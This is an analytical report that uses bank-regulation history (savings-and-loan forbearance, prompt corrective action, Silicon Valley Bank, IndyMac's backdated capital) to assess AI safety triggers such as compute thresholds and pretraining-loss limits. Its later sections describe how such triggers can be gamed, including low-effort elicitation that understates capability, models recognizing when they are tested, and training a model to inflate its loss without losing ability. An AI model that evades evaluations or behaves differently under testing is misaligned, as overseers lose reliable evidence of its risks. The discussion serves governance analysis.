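The officials who defended forbearance for savings and loans predicted that the institutions would recover when interest rates returned to normal. Some did, so the prediction wasn't absurd. But the officials didn't specify what rate would count as normal or when an institution had to be solvent again, so when rates fell and hundreds of institutions were still insolvent, nobody had to admit that the policy had failed, and the Board could keep waiting.

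The FDIC's certificates also relied on later recovery, but they set terms for the meantime. A bank had to show in advance how it could become profitable, accept limits while it was weak, and start paying as soon as it had income. The FDIC kept wide discretion over which banks to admit and when to arrange a merger. It used fixed conditions mainly to stop a bank from becoming more dangerous while the FDIC waited for it to recover.

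An AI developer that promises safeguards it does not yet have is asking for similar patience. By analogy with the savings banks, a developer that is late with its safeguards could keep its existing products on the market but could not train a more capable model until the safeguards were ready. Developers can rely less on luck than the lenders could, however. A fall in interest rates restored the value of the lenders' mortgages without any work on their part, but someone has to build the missing safeguards.

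## Prompt corrective action and whether legal triggers act in time

In December 1991 Congress enacted prompt corrective action, its version of Benston and Kaufman's proposal, as section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. When a bank's capital ratio falls into the lowest category, the law generally requires regulators to close the bank within 90 days.

Regulators seem to have mostly followed the law once a bank crossed a threshold. The larger problem has been that banks crossed the thresholds too late to avoid heavy losses, or failed without crossing one.

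### The five categories

Congress named five categories of bank and left most of the numbers to regulators. Its one firm limit is that the threshold for the lowest category can't be below 2 percent of total assets. The ratios in this table, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, applied to national banks in July 2026. Regulators amended the rule in December 2025 but kept these ratios.

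| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

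The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. An ordinary business loan counts in full, but a US Treasury bond counts as zero because the government is very unlikely to default. Common equity is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 capital adds some kinds of preferred stock, and total capital adds weaker items such as reserves for bad loans. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, without weighting.

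One bad ratio is enough to move a bank down. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent tier 1 capital, but a leverage ratio of only 3.5 percent. That bank is undercapitalized. (The General Accounting Office, or GAO, is now called the Government Accountability Office.)

### What regulators must do and what they may do

The next table summarizes the main actions in the text of the law, from govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

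| Category | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalized | The bank may not pay a dividend or management fee that would leave it undercapitalized | Regulators may treat an unsafe bank as one category lower |
| Undercapitalized | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth, and gets approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business | Regulators may use any measure from the list in the next row |
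| Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators take at least one measure from a list that includes ordering the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink or replace its managers; executives need approval for bonuses and raises | Regulators may take several of these measures and add restrictions from the lowest category |
| Critically undercapitalized | The bank stops paying its subordinated debt after 60 days and needs the FDIC's approval for unusual transactions; regulators close it within 90 days or document a better course | Regulators may replace closure with another action for 90 days at a time, if the FDIC agrees |

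Regulators must act when a bank is significantly undercapitalized, but they have some choice of measures. Unless they determine that these steps would not help, they must make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits. The interest cap addresses the problem in Texas in the 1980s, when insolvent lenders bid up interest rates on deposits.

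A weak bank also can't gain time by promising a plan and failing to deliver it. The plan must state how much capital the bank will have in each year, and regulators may accept it only if it uses realistic assumptions and is likely to succeed. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. If the bank misses the deadline for submitting the plan or doesn't carry it out, regulators treat it like a significantly undercapitalized bank. An AI developer that defers a mitigation usually has no such deadline and no guarantor.

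The 90 days before closure can stretch to about a year. If regulators choose another course, their decision lapses after 90 days unless they renew it. They must close the bank if it is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed the threshold. Even then, they can make an exception if the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, has sound or improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. An official who wants to keep waiting therefore has to sign a statement that could look very bad later, which is probably a useful deterrent if Kane was right about how much officials value their reputations.

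The law explicitly allows regulators to go beyond what it requires. But they can downgrade an unsafe bank only one category below the one its capital ratios put it in, and never into the lowest. A well capitalized bank would become adequately capitalized, a category with few restrictions. The power to downgrade is therefore weakest against a bank that has strong ratios and some other serious problem.

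If a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must explain within six months why the bank failed and how well the agency supervised it. Congress loosened this requirement when failures were most common. Until 2010, a review followed any loss above $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. Congress raised the threshold to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, then lowered it in two steps to the current $50 million. A practical reason for the increase was that inspectors general would otherwise have had to review a great many small banks at once.

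### One bank's path to closure

Suppose a bank called Millbrook has assets of $1 billion and capital of $60 million at the end of March. Assume that all its capital is tangible common equity and that its leverage ratio decides its category. At 6 percent, Millbrook is well capitalized, although it has lent heavily to property developers who are running out of money.

By the end of June the bank has written off $15 million of loans. Its capital is $45 million, or 4.6 percent of its remaining assets, so it counts as adequately capitalized. It can still pay a dividend, as long as the payment doesn't take its capital below 4 percent of assets.

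By the end of September, Millbrook has lost another $12 million, which leaves a ratio of 3.4 percent. It is now undercapitalized and must stop growing. It has until about the middle of November to submit a plan, and its regulator then generally has 60 days to rule on the plan. Millbrook's parent company must guarantee up to about $49 million.

The regulator is still reading the plan at the end of December, when a further loss of $9 million takes the ratio to 2.5 percent and makes Millbrook significantly undercapitalized. The regulator orders it to sell shares and caps the interest it pays, but nobody wants to buy shares in a bank that might close within months.

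At the end of March, a year after the story began, the ratio is 1.7 percent and Millbrook is critically undercapitalized. The regulator must close it by June 29 or explain, with the FDIC's agreement, why another action would work better. If the regulator and the FDIC keep renewing the decision not to close it, Millbrook could stay open into the following year.

Millbrook owes $940 million, nearly all of it to depositors with insured accounts. Its accounts still value its assets at $956 million, $16 million more than it owes, so closing it should cost the insurer nothing. But a buyer who examines the remaining loans offers only $700 million for all the assets. The insurer loses about $240 million, a quarter of the assets' recorded value, although everyone has met every deadline.

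Millbrook's managers may not have lied. A developer can keep paying interest for months out of the loan itself, as happened at the savings and loans, so the loss appears in the accounts long after the loan has gone bad.

### An easy first decade

Early results looked very good. GAO reported in 2007 that the number of banks and savings institutions in the three lowest capital categories had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. No bank or savings institution failed between June 2004 and January 2007. For the institutions GAO examined, regulators had generally applied the law as written, and they had closed, sold or merged those that could not raise new capital.

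GAO gave part of the credit to a strong economy, and the law's share is unclear. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that both adequately capitalized and undercapitalized banks raised their capital ratios in response to the law, without making riskier loans to compensate. This is the best evidence that the triggers helped even without firing, because many of these banks were still above the thresholds. But new international capital rules took effect at about the same time, so the triggers' separate effect is hard to measure.

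In a 1995 study that GAO cites, Jones and King found that most banks at significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new thresholds. Peek and Rosengren found that examiners generally knew about a bank's problems before its capital fell far enough to force them to act.

A supporter of the law could answer that it was meant as a backstop. In most of the cases GAO reviewed in 2007, regulators had responded to a bank's problems before its capital declined. If supervisors always did this, a late trigger would do little harm, since it would matter only when their judgment had failed. The financial crisis soon tested whether supervisors would act early.

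### The crisis of 2007 to 2010

From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. GAO followed what happened to them.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

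Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the three lowest categories, so the trigger missed only about 8 percent of failures. But all 270 banks that it caught before they failed still cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. The law aims to close a bank while it still has capital of about 2 percent, so the accounts must have greatly overstated what the assets would fetch. Hurried sales during a crisis explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

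The median loss at the 25 banks that the trigger missed was almost the same, at 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison shows that crossing a threshold gave the insurer little protection, but it can't show what would have happened without the law, because all the banks were subject to it and may have held more capital as a result.

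The speed of the banks' decline was part of the problem. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two quarters or less in the lower categories. Forty percent of them went straight to significantly or critically undercapitalized, skipping the stage at which a bank has to submit a plan. The regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for such a sharp downturn. This is a serious limitation, because banks fail in large numbers mainly during sharp downturns.

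Two later studies support the same conclusion. In a comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Balla, Prescott and Walter found that the FDIC's losses on failed banks, relative to assets, were no lower in 2007 to 2013 than in 1986 to 1992, before the law took effect. Cole and White (2017) estimated that late closure accounted for as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent, of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected to lose on 433 commercial banks.

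Delay had accounted for slightly more than half of the cost in the Budget Office's study of savings and loans. The studies measured delay differently, so the fall to 37 percent may not reflect progress. The Budget Office started counting when an institution became insolvent by tangible capital, whereas Cole and White allowed for bad loans that a bank had not yet written down. Cole and White wanted regulators to make banks write down such loans sooner, so that the existing capital triggers would take effect earlier.

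Today's thresholds are also somewhat higher. In 2010 a bank needed a tier 1 capital ratio of only 4 percent to be adequately capitalized, compared with 6 percent now, and there was no separate requirement for common equity. Higher thresholds should make the trigger fire earlier, though they don't make banks recognize losses any faster. The 2 percent threshold for closing a bank has not changed.

### Why judgment did not fill the gap

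Regulators could have acted earlier without a trigger, and they had the information to do so. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time between being put on a list and failing was 631 days.

Regulators often acted long after the warning signs appeared. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action other than prompt corrective action until the last 180 days before failure. For 28 percent, the first such action came in the last 90 days. After June 2009, these shares fell to about 22 and 8 percent. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on supervisors to act before a late trigger does, although it also shows that they can learn from experience.

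GAO tested whether other measures would have given an earlier warning. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at similar healthy banks. The failed banks also held fewer assets they could sell quickly and concentrated their lending more, especially in commercial property.

A model that combined several measures did better still. Early in 2008, it estimated an average chance of failure within a year of about 20 percent for the 25 banks that the capital trigger would miss, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but at those odds about four out of five such banks would survive the year. Closing a bank on this evidence would be reckless, but a rule that stopped its dividends or its growth would be much easier to defend, because a false alarm would do little harm.

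Regulators valued prompt corrective action for other reasons. It gave state officials a way to close a bank despite heavy pressure to be lenient, and the FDIC said 90 days' notice let buyers study a failing bank and offer more for it. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system, but only two ranked abolishing it among their top three options.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was well capitalized under the law when it failed on March 10, 2023, so its capital level did not trigger prompt corrective action. Its holding company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

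SVB served technology companies and their investors. When money poured into that industry, the bank's assets grew from about $56 billion at the end of 2018 to $209 billion four years later. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which section 38 requires, describes how SVB put much of the money into long-term Treasury bonds and mortgage securities that were very unlikely to default. But about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

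Then interest rates rose, and old bonds lost value for the same reason that the savings and loans' mortgages had. SVB could still get its money back by holding the bonds until they matured, so it would realize the losses only if it sold.

Most of these losses did not affect SVB's ratios. Accounting rules let a bank record a bond at roughly what it cost if the bank intends to hold it to maturity and is able to, and SVB classified most of its bonds this way. The bank had to show losses in its accounts on bonds it might sell sooner, but the capital rules let all but the largest banks leave those losses out of their ratios, and SVB did. Risk weights didn't reflect these losses either, because they measure the risk that a borrower will default, and Treasury bonds have a weight of zero.

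The argument for the accounting rule is reasonable, but it assumes that depositors stay. Changes in bond prices don't matter to a bank that never has to sell, and deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise. SVB's capital ratio therefore depended on its customers staying, and nobody had to test that assumption before calculating the ratio.

At the end of 2022, SVB had more than $15 billion in unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, equal to 89 percent of its core capital, GAO reported soon after the bank failed. SVB's books showed equity of $15.5 billion. Subtracting the losses would have left equity of about 0.3 to 2 percent of assets, depending on how much the losses reduced the bank's taxes. On that measure, SVB was at or close to the threshold for closure.

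On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on March 10, and California's regulator closed it that morning. The FDIC first estimated its loss at $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

Counting the bond losses would have made the trigger fire, but perhaps not in time. If SVB had first crossed the 2 percent threshold at the end of December, the 90 days would have run out three weeks after the bank failed. But the losses had been building through 2022, so a quarterly test might have caught them earlier. GAO notes that unrealized losses were high across the industry that year, so the test would also have caught other banks, most of which survived.

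### What the supervisors knew

Supervisors had noticed some of the danger, as they had before 2008. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco wrote in 2018 that SVB's funding was concentrated and could leave at short notice. In August 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. Yet according to GAO, from 2018 until the summer of 2022 they gave the bank the best possible rating for managing this risk. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in the *Key Takeaways* from its own review that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become.

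In May 2022 the examiners gave SVB seven more months to correct one of the problems. They lowered its overall rating that summer and began to draft an informal agreement that would have held its directors responsible for improvements. The draft went back and forth between San Francisco and Washington and was still unfinished when the bank failed.

Signature Bank in New York, which was also well capitalized, failed two days after SVB. The FDIC had first recommended improvements to Signature's liquidity planning in 2018, and some of those recommendations were still open in 2023. The FDIC took its only enforcement action against the bank the day before it closed.

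GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures required examiners to consider the number of unresolved problems at a bank when deciding whether to get tougher, but did not specify how many were too many. SVB had about three times as many unresolved problems as the average bank in its supervisory group. Federal Reserve officials argued that more specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerged, but SVB's examiners had plenty of discretion and were slow to use it.

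### The call for triggers not based on capital

In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators formed a working group and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of adding them. A separate 2010 law already required the Federal Reserve to set up early triggers for large bank holding companies, using a range of forward-looking measures. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finalized it.

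After the 2023 bank failures, GAO asked Congress to require such triggers. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for escalating problems, according to GAO.

The FDIC's main objection was that the danger signs from the last crisis might not be relevant to the next one. SVB's failure suggests that this worry is justified. Experts in the 2011 survey favored triggers for bad loans and for concentrated lending, but SVB's main problem was its bonds, and examiners rated its asset quality as satisfactory until the end. In 2011, GAO measured liquidity as the value of a bank's securities relative to its debts, on the theory that the bank could sell the securities quickly. By 2021 SVB owned $125 billion of securities and would have looked extremely safe on this measure. If regulators had adopted these triggers in 2011, SVB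 probably would not have tripped them.

Triggers based on other measures would have worked in time. Uninsured deposits already equaled 70 percent of SVB's assets in 2018, compared with a median of 31 percent at similar banks. From 2019 to 2021 its assets grew by 198 percent, against a median of 33 percent. A growth limit would also have caught many of the worst savings and loans, so it is probably the best single candidate. But these measures are easier to choose now that we know how SVB failed.

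A trigger can avoid this guesswork if it is based on how long a known problem has gone uncorrected. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious problem remains open after a full examination cycle, and they must explain in writing if they decide against it. GAO calculates that this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement at Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it. The FDIC has said that it plans to make escalation the expected response.

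This kind of rule lets the people who know the bank judge what is dangerous, but limits how long they can then do nothing. An AI developer could apply it to safety problems that its own testers have reported. However, examiners or testers may hesitate to record a finding if they know it will set a deadline for action. Karnofsky described a similar pressure not to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

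### When officials soften a trigger

The trigger never fired at SVB, and it fired too late at most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis. Both problems come from what the trigger measures or where its threshold is set. A third problem arises when a bank crosses the threshold early enough but officials weaken the required response. Stricter deadlines would help with that problem, but they would not have helped at SVB. Similarly, a rule that stops an AI company's release within 24 hours of a failed test gives no protection if the test doesn't detect the danger.

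There is fairly little evidence that regulators applied the capital triggers leniently. GAO's 2007 review found that they generally complied with the law, which requires written findings and joint approvals that make quiet leniency harder than it was in the 1980s. The largest banks may have been treated more favorably. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that big banks with too little capital were more likely than smaller ones to receive financial help or extra time.

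In 1994 Congress softened section 39 of the same 1991 law, giving regulators considerable freedom over how and when to use it. The section covers standards for a bank's management, pay, assets and earnings, and could have supplied the missing triggers. The FDIC told GAO that it had used section 39 to escalate a problem only three times since January 2018, and the Federal Reserve had not used it that way. The Federal Reserve had also not issued enforceable standards on governance and risk management under the section, which GAO thinks may have delayed action against SVB.

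The 1991 law also requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which often means losses for uninsured depositors. An exception allows more generous treatment if the cheapest method would seriously harm the financial system. Officials used it in March 2023 to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature Bank. Somewhat as in Lohmann's model, the law makes the exception burdensome to use. The Treasury must document the decision and notify Congress, GAO must review it, and the FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on the industry.

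Unlike the penalty in Lohmann's model, this charge falls mainly on other banks. Neither the officials who make the exception nor the depositors they rescue pay it. The charge therefore does little to stop large depositors from expecting the same treatment next time, and depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid a risky bank.

### What the rigidity costs

The main arguments against strict triggers are that they reduce lending and close banks that might have recovered. When many banks lose money at once, a rule that makes them rebuild capital can lead them to cut loans just when businesses need credit. An industry group made this complaint to GAO and added that the thresholds stop banks from using their capital as a cushion. The prospect of closure can also deter investors who might have saved a bank, as it did at Millbrook.

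Peek and Rosengren studied New England during the property bust around 1990 and found that banks under formal enforcement orders cut their lending more than other banks with similar capital. These orders came before the prompt corrective action triggers took effect, so the result concerns strict supervision in general. Some of the loans these banks cut were ones that a weak bank should not make. A careful estimate of the harm would have to separate those from loans to sound businesses that could not borrow elsewhere, which is difficult.

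Evidence that regulators closed many viable banks under the law is weaker. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the smallest loss was 1 percent of assets. If regulators had often closed basically sound banks, at least some failures should have cost the fund nothing, because a buyer would have paid enough to cover the deposits. Forced sales in a crisis fetch low prices, so a loss doesn't prove that a bank was beyond saving, but low prices can't easily explain a median loss of more than a quarter of assets.

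Regulators rarely close a sound bank, partly because the threshold is so low. A bank with tangible equity of 2 percent is nearly always in deep trouble, which also means that regulators usually close unsound banks late. Raising the threshold to 4 percent would probably reduce the insurer's losses but also lead regulators to close some banks that would have recovered. In the 2011 survey, 20 of the 29 experts thought that raising the closure threshold would make the system more effective.

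Closing a bank is nearly impossible to undo, because its customers leave and its owners lose everything. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before closing one. A pause in training or selling an AI model is easier to reverse, although the company may lose customers or its lead in the meantime. A developer could therefore set a much earlier trigger for a short pause than a bank regulator can for closure, and accept more false alarms.

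## How triggers are gamed and how measures go stale

A rule that attaches a penalty to a number gives people a reason to change the number. Gaming a trigger means changing the measurement, or the conduct being measured, so that the trigger doesn't fire even though the danger is the same. A measure can also fail when everyone is honest, because the business or the technology has changed since the measure was chosen.

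Triggers can fail in four ways, which need different remedies:

- A company falsifies the measure by reporting a figure that it knows is wrong.
- A company manages its conduct so that its figures, although true, stay just on the safe side of the line.
- A company or a regulator redefines the line by changing the threshold or what counts toward it.
- A measure goes stale when it stops tracking the danger although nobody cheats.

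Auditors can catch a false figure, but they are little help with a stale measure, because every figure they check will be correct. Redefinition is the hardest to judge, because it can be used to repair a stale measure or to evade a trigger, as when the Bank Board redefined capital in the 1980s to avoid closing insolvent lenders.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

In the spring of 2008 IndyMac Bank, a California mortgage lender, was about to lose its "well capitalized" status. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, had proposed corrections to the accounts for the quarter ending March 31 that would have lowered its total capital ratio below 10 percent. IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with banks.

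On May 9 IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the auditor and a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which then regulated savings institutions. The chief executive asked to count new money from IndyMac's parent company in the quarter that had ended on March 31, and the director agreed. The parent contributed $50 million the day of the call, and IndyMac recorded $18 million of it, the amount it needed to reach 10 percent, in the earlier quarter.

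These details come from the Treasury inspector general's report *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). It concludes that the entry broke accounting rules because, by the end of the quarter, the parent had not even given a written promise to pay. The auditors told investigators that they accepted the entry only because the regulator had approved it.

The OTS gave IndyMac the worst possible rating six weeks after the call and closed it on July 11, which cost the deposit insurer an estimated $10.7 billion. The backdating probably added little to that cost, because the restriction was mild and the bank had only two months left. But it shows that putting an outsider in charge of a trigger doesn't work if the outsider is willing to help the company avoid it.

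Treasury OIG examined five other cases. In one, a senior OTS official told the regional office to have the institution backdate its new capital. In another, the OTS objected, the institution went ahead anyway, and the OTS let the entry stand. The OTS made only one of the six institutions reverse its entry. It had found the five by checking 82 amended reports that raised an institution's capital, so outright backdating seems to have been uncommon. However, that search could miss money that an institution backdated in its original report.

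### Convenient estimates near a threshold

Managers can avoid setting off a trigger by choosing a convenient estimate, without making a false entry. Suppose a bank has capital of $101 million and risk-weighted assets of $1 billion, a ratio of 10.1 percent. A borrower who owes it $10 million is struggling. If the managers expect to lose a tenth of the loan, they set aside $1 million and the ratio falls to 10 percent, so the bank is still well capitalized. If they expect to lose half, they set aside $5 million and the ratio falls to 9.6 percent. Both estimates might be defensible, but managers this close to the line have a reason to prefer the smaller loss.

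Two of the OTS cases began with an estimate of this kind. At one institution, examiners wanted a larger reserve for bad loans, which would have taken the institution below the well-capitalized threshold. At the other, the auditor required a write-down of securities. Both institutions filled the gap with backdated money. Examiners later found that the second hadn't needed to, because accounting errors had made its capital look too low.

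Two cases cannot show how often banks delay losses to stay above a threshold. Cole and White's study of bank failures is better evidence that slow write-downs are expensive. But a bank can be slow to write down loans for other reasons, such as honest optimism about its borrowers.

### Gaming a decision-maker's discretion

IndyMac's cheating worked because an official used discretion he should not have had when the chief executive asked him to. So although the 10 percent threshold gave the bank a reason to cheat, the case is not a strong argument against fixed thresholds.

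A company can also influence an official with a forecast. The finance chief of the institution with the small loan reserve warned examiners that reporting a lower capital category could start a liquidity crisis. Such a warning is hard to resist because it could well be true, as this one could have been, and an official who ignores it risks the blame if the institution fails. Lobbying and hopeful forecasts had also helped keep insolvent savings and loans open in the 1980s.

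An AI developer that must persuade an agency that its model is safe enough can also game the process. It can choose optimistic assumptions throughout its safety case, the evidence-backed argument it makes to the agency. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider even an imperfect numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete measure.

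### Tests that understate what a model can do

Most AI safety policies rely on capability tests. The results of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

A company that wants a low score can stop improving the test setup early and report the result truthfully. A rushed team could get the same score by accident. Requiring companies to publish how much effort they put into testing, or to let outsiders try to raise the score, would help in both cases without anyone having to prove a motive.

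Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models to increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Even careful testers could then miss dangerous abilities.

Tests also go stale as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. If a model passes nearly every available test, the tests can't establish that bound, as Anthropic found in biology. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, said capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that if-then commitments give them.

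These weaknesses explain the interest in measures that do not depend on how hard anyone tests the finished model, such as training compute and pretraining loss.

### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a convenient trigger because engineers can estimate it before training begins and because hardware and electricity records make it risky to report a false figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models.

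A developer could try to stay below a compute threshold by stopping the main training run early and doing the rest of the work later. California's definition prevents this by counting the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

But the threshold already seems to be going stale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so California's broad way of counting would not bring those models above the threshold. A commenter in the same discussion thinks the largest of the 2026 models probably used more.

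Nothing suggests that Anthropic was deliberately staying below the threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the company had been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now matter more than the size of a single training run. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on its own research.

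Caputo (2025) had warned of this problem almost two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, but companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by three quarters every year. A threshold ten times lower would then be as outdated in about 20 months as the old one is now. It would also catch more models from developers who use less efficient methods and are far from the frontier.

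This criticism applies to the compute used to train one model. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on all the compute a company devotes to AI research, which Lifland favors, is therefore less likely to go stale in the same way. It would still be harder to enforce if someone could train a capable model on a small, unmonitored cluster.

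### How pretraining loss works

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards good results.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning:

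loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens scored, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

AI Engineer's *Pretraining and midtraining* illustrates the process with the words "build the index". The model first predicts "the" from "build", then predicts "index" from "build the". If it gives "the" a probability of 50 percent and "index" a probability of 10 percent, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.50. A better model that gives the same words 60 and 20 percent has a loss of 1.06.

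Perplexity is another way to express the same result, calculated by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of the loss. The weaker model's perplexity is about 4.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. The better model's perplexity is 2.9.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards.

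The case for using loss as a trigger is that important abilities have appeared as loss fell. Kanchwala reports that GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A loss trigger has a real advantage here, because capability tests can detect only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

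Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The proposal has a measure and the beginnings of a release condition, but it sets no threshold. Larsen and colleagues add that it doesn't specify who would judge compliance, a gap that remains in Altman and Brockman's later proposal for successive thresholds.

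Developers would need to fill those gaps quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. If that rate continued, a successor would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, around February 2027.

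### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also summarizes broad ability in one number, is less likely than a benchmark to reach a maximum score, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit.

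One limitation of loss as a measure is that it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
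| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously.

The relationship between loss and capability has also shifted in the other direction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but its capability scores did not accelerate as much. Any fixed loss threshold would therefore have corresponded to different levels of capability at different times.

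Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, either by changing how it ends pretraining or by adding another training objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose no sales.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model could probably manage without using the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. A developer could also use a subtler version, training the model to give a probability of 10^-30 to a dispensable symbol that makes up one in every thousand tokens. That would add more than 0.06 to the loss, about twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model.

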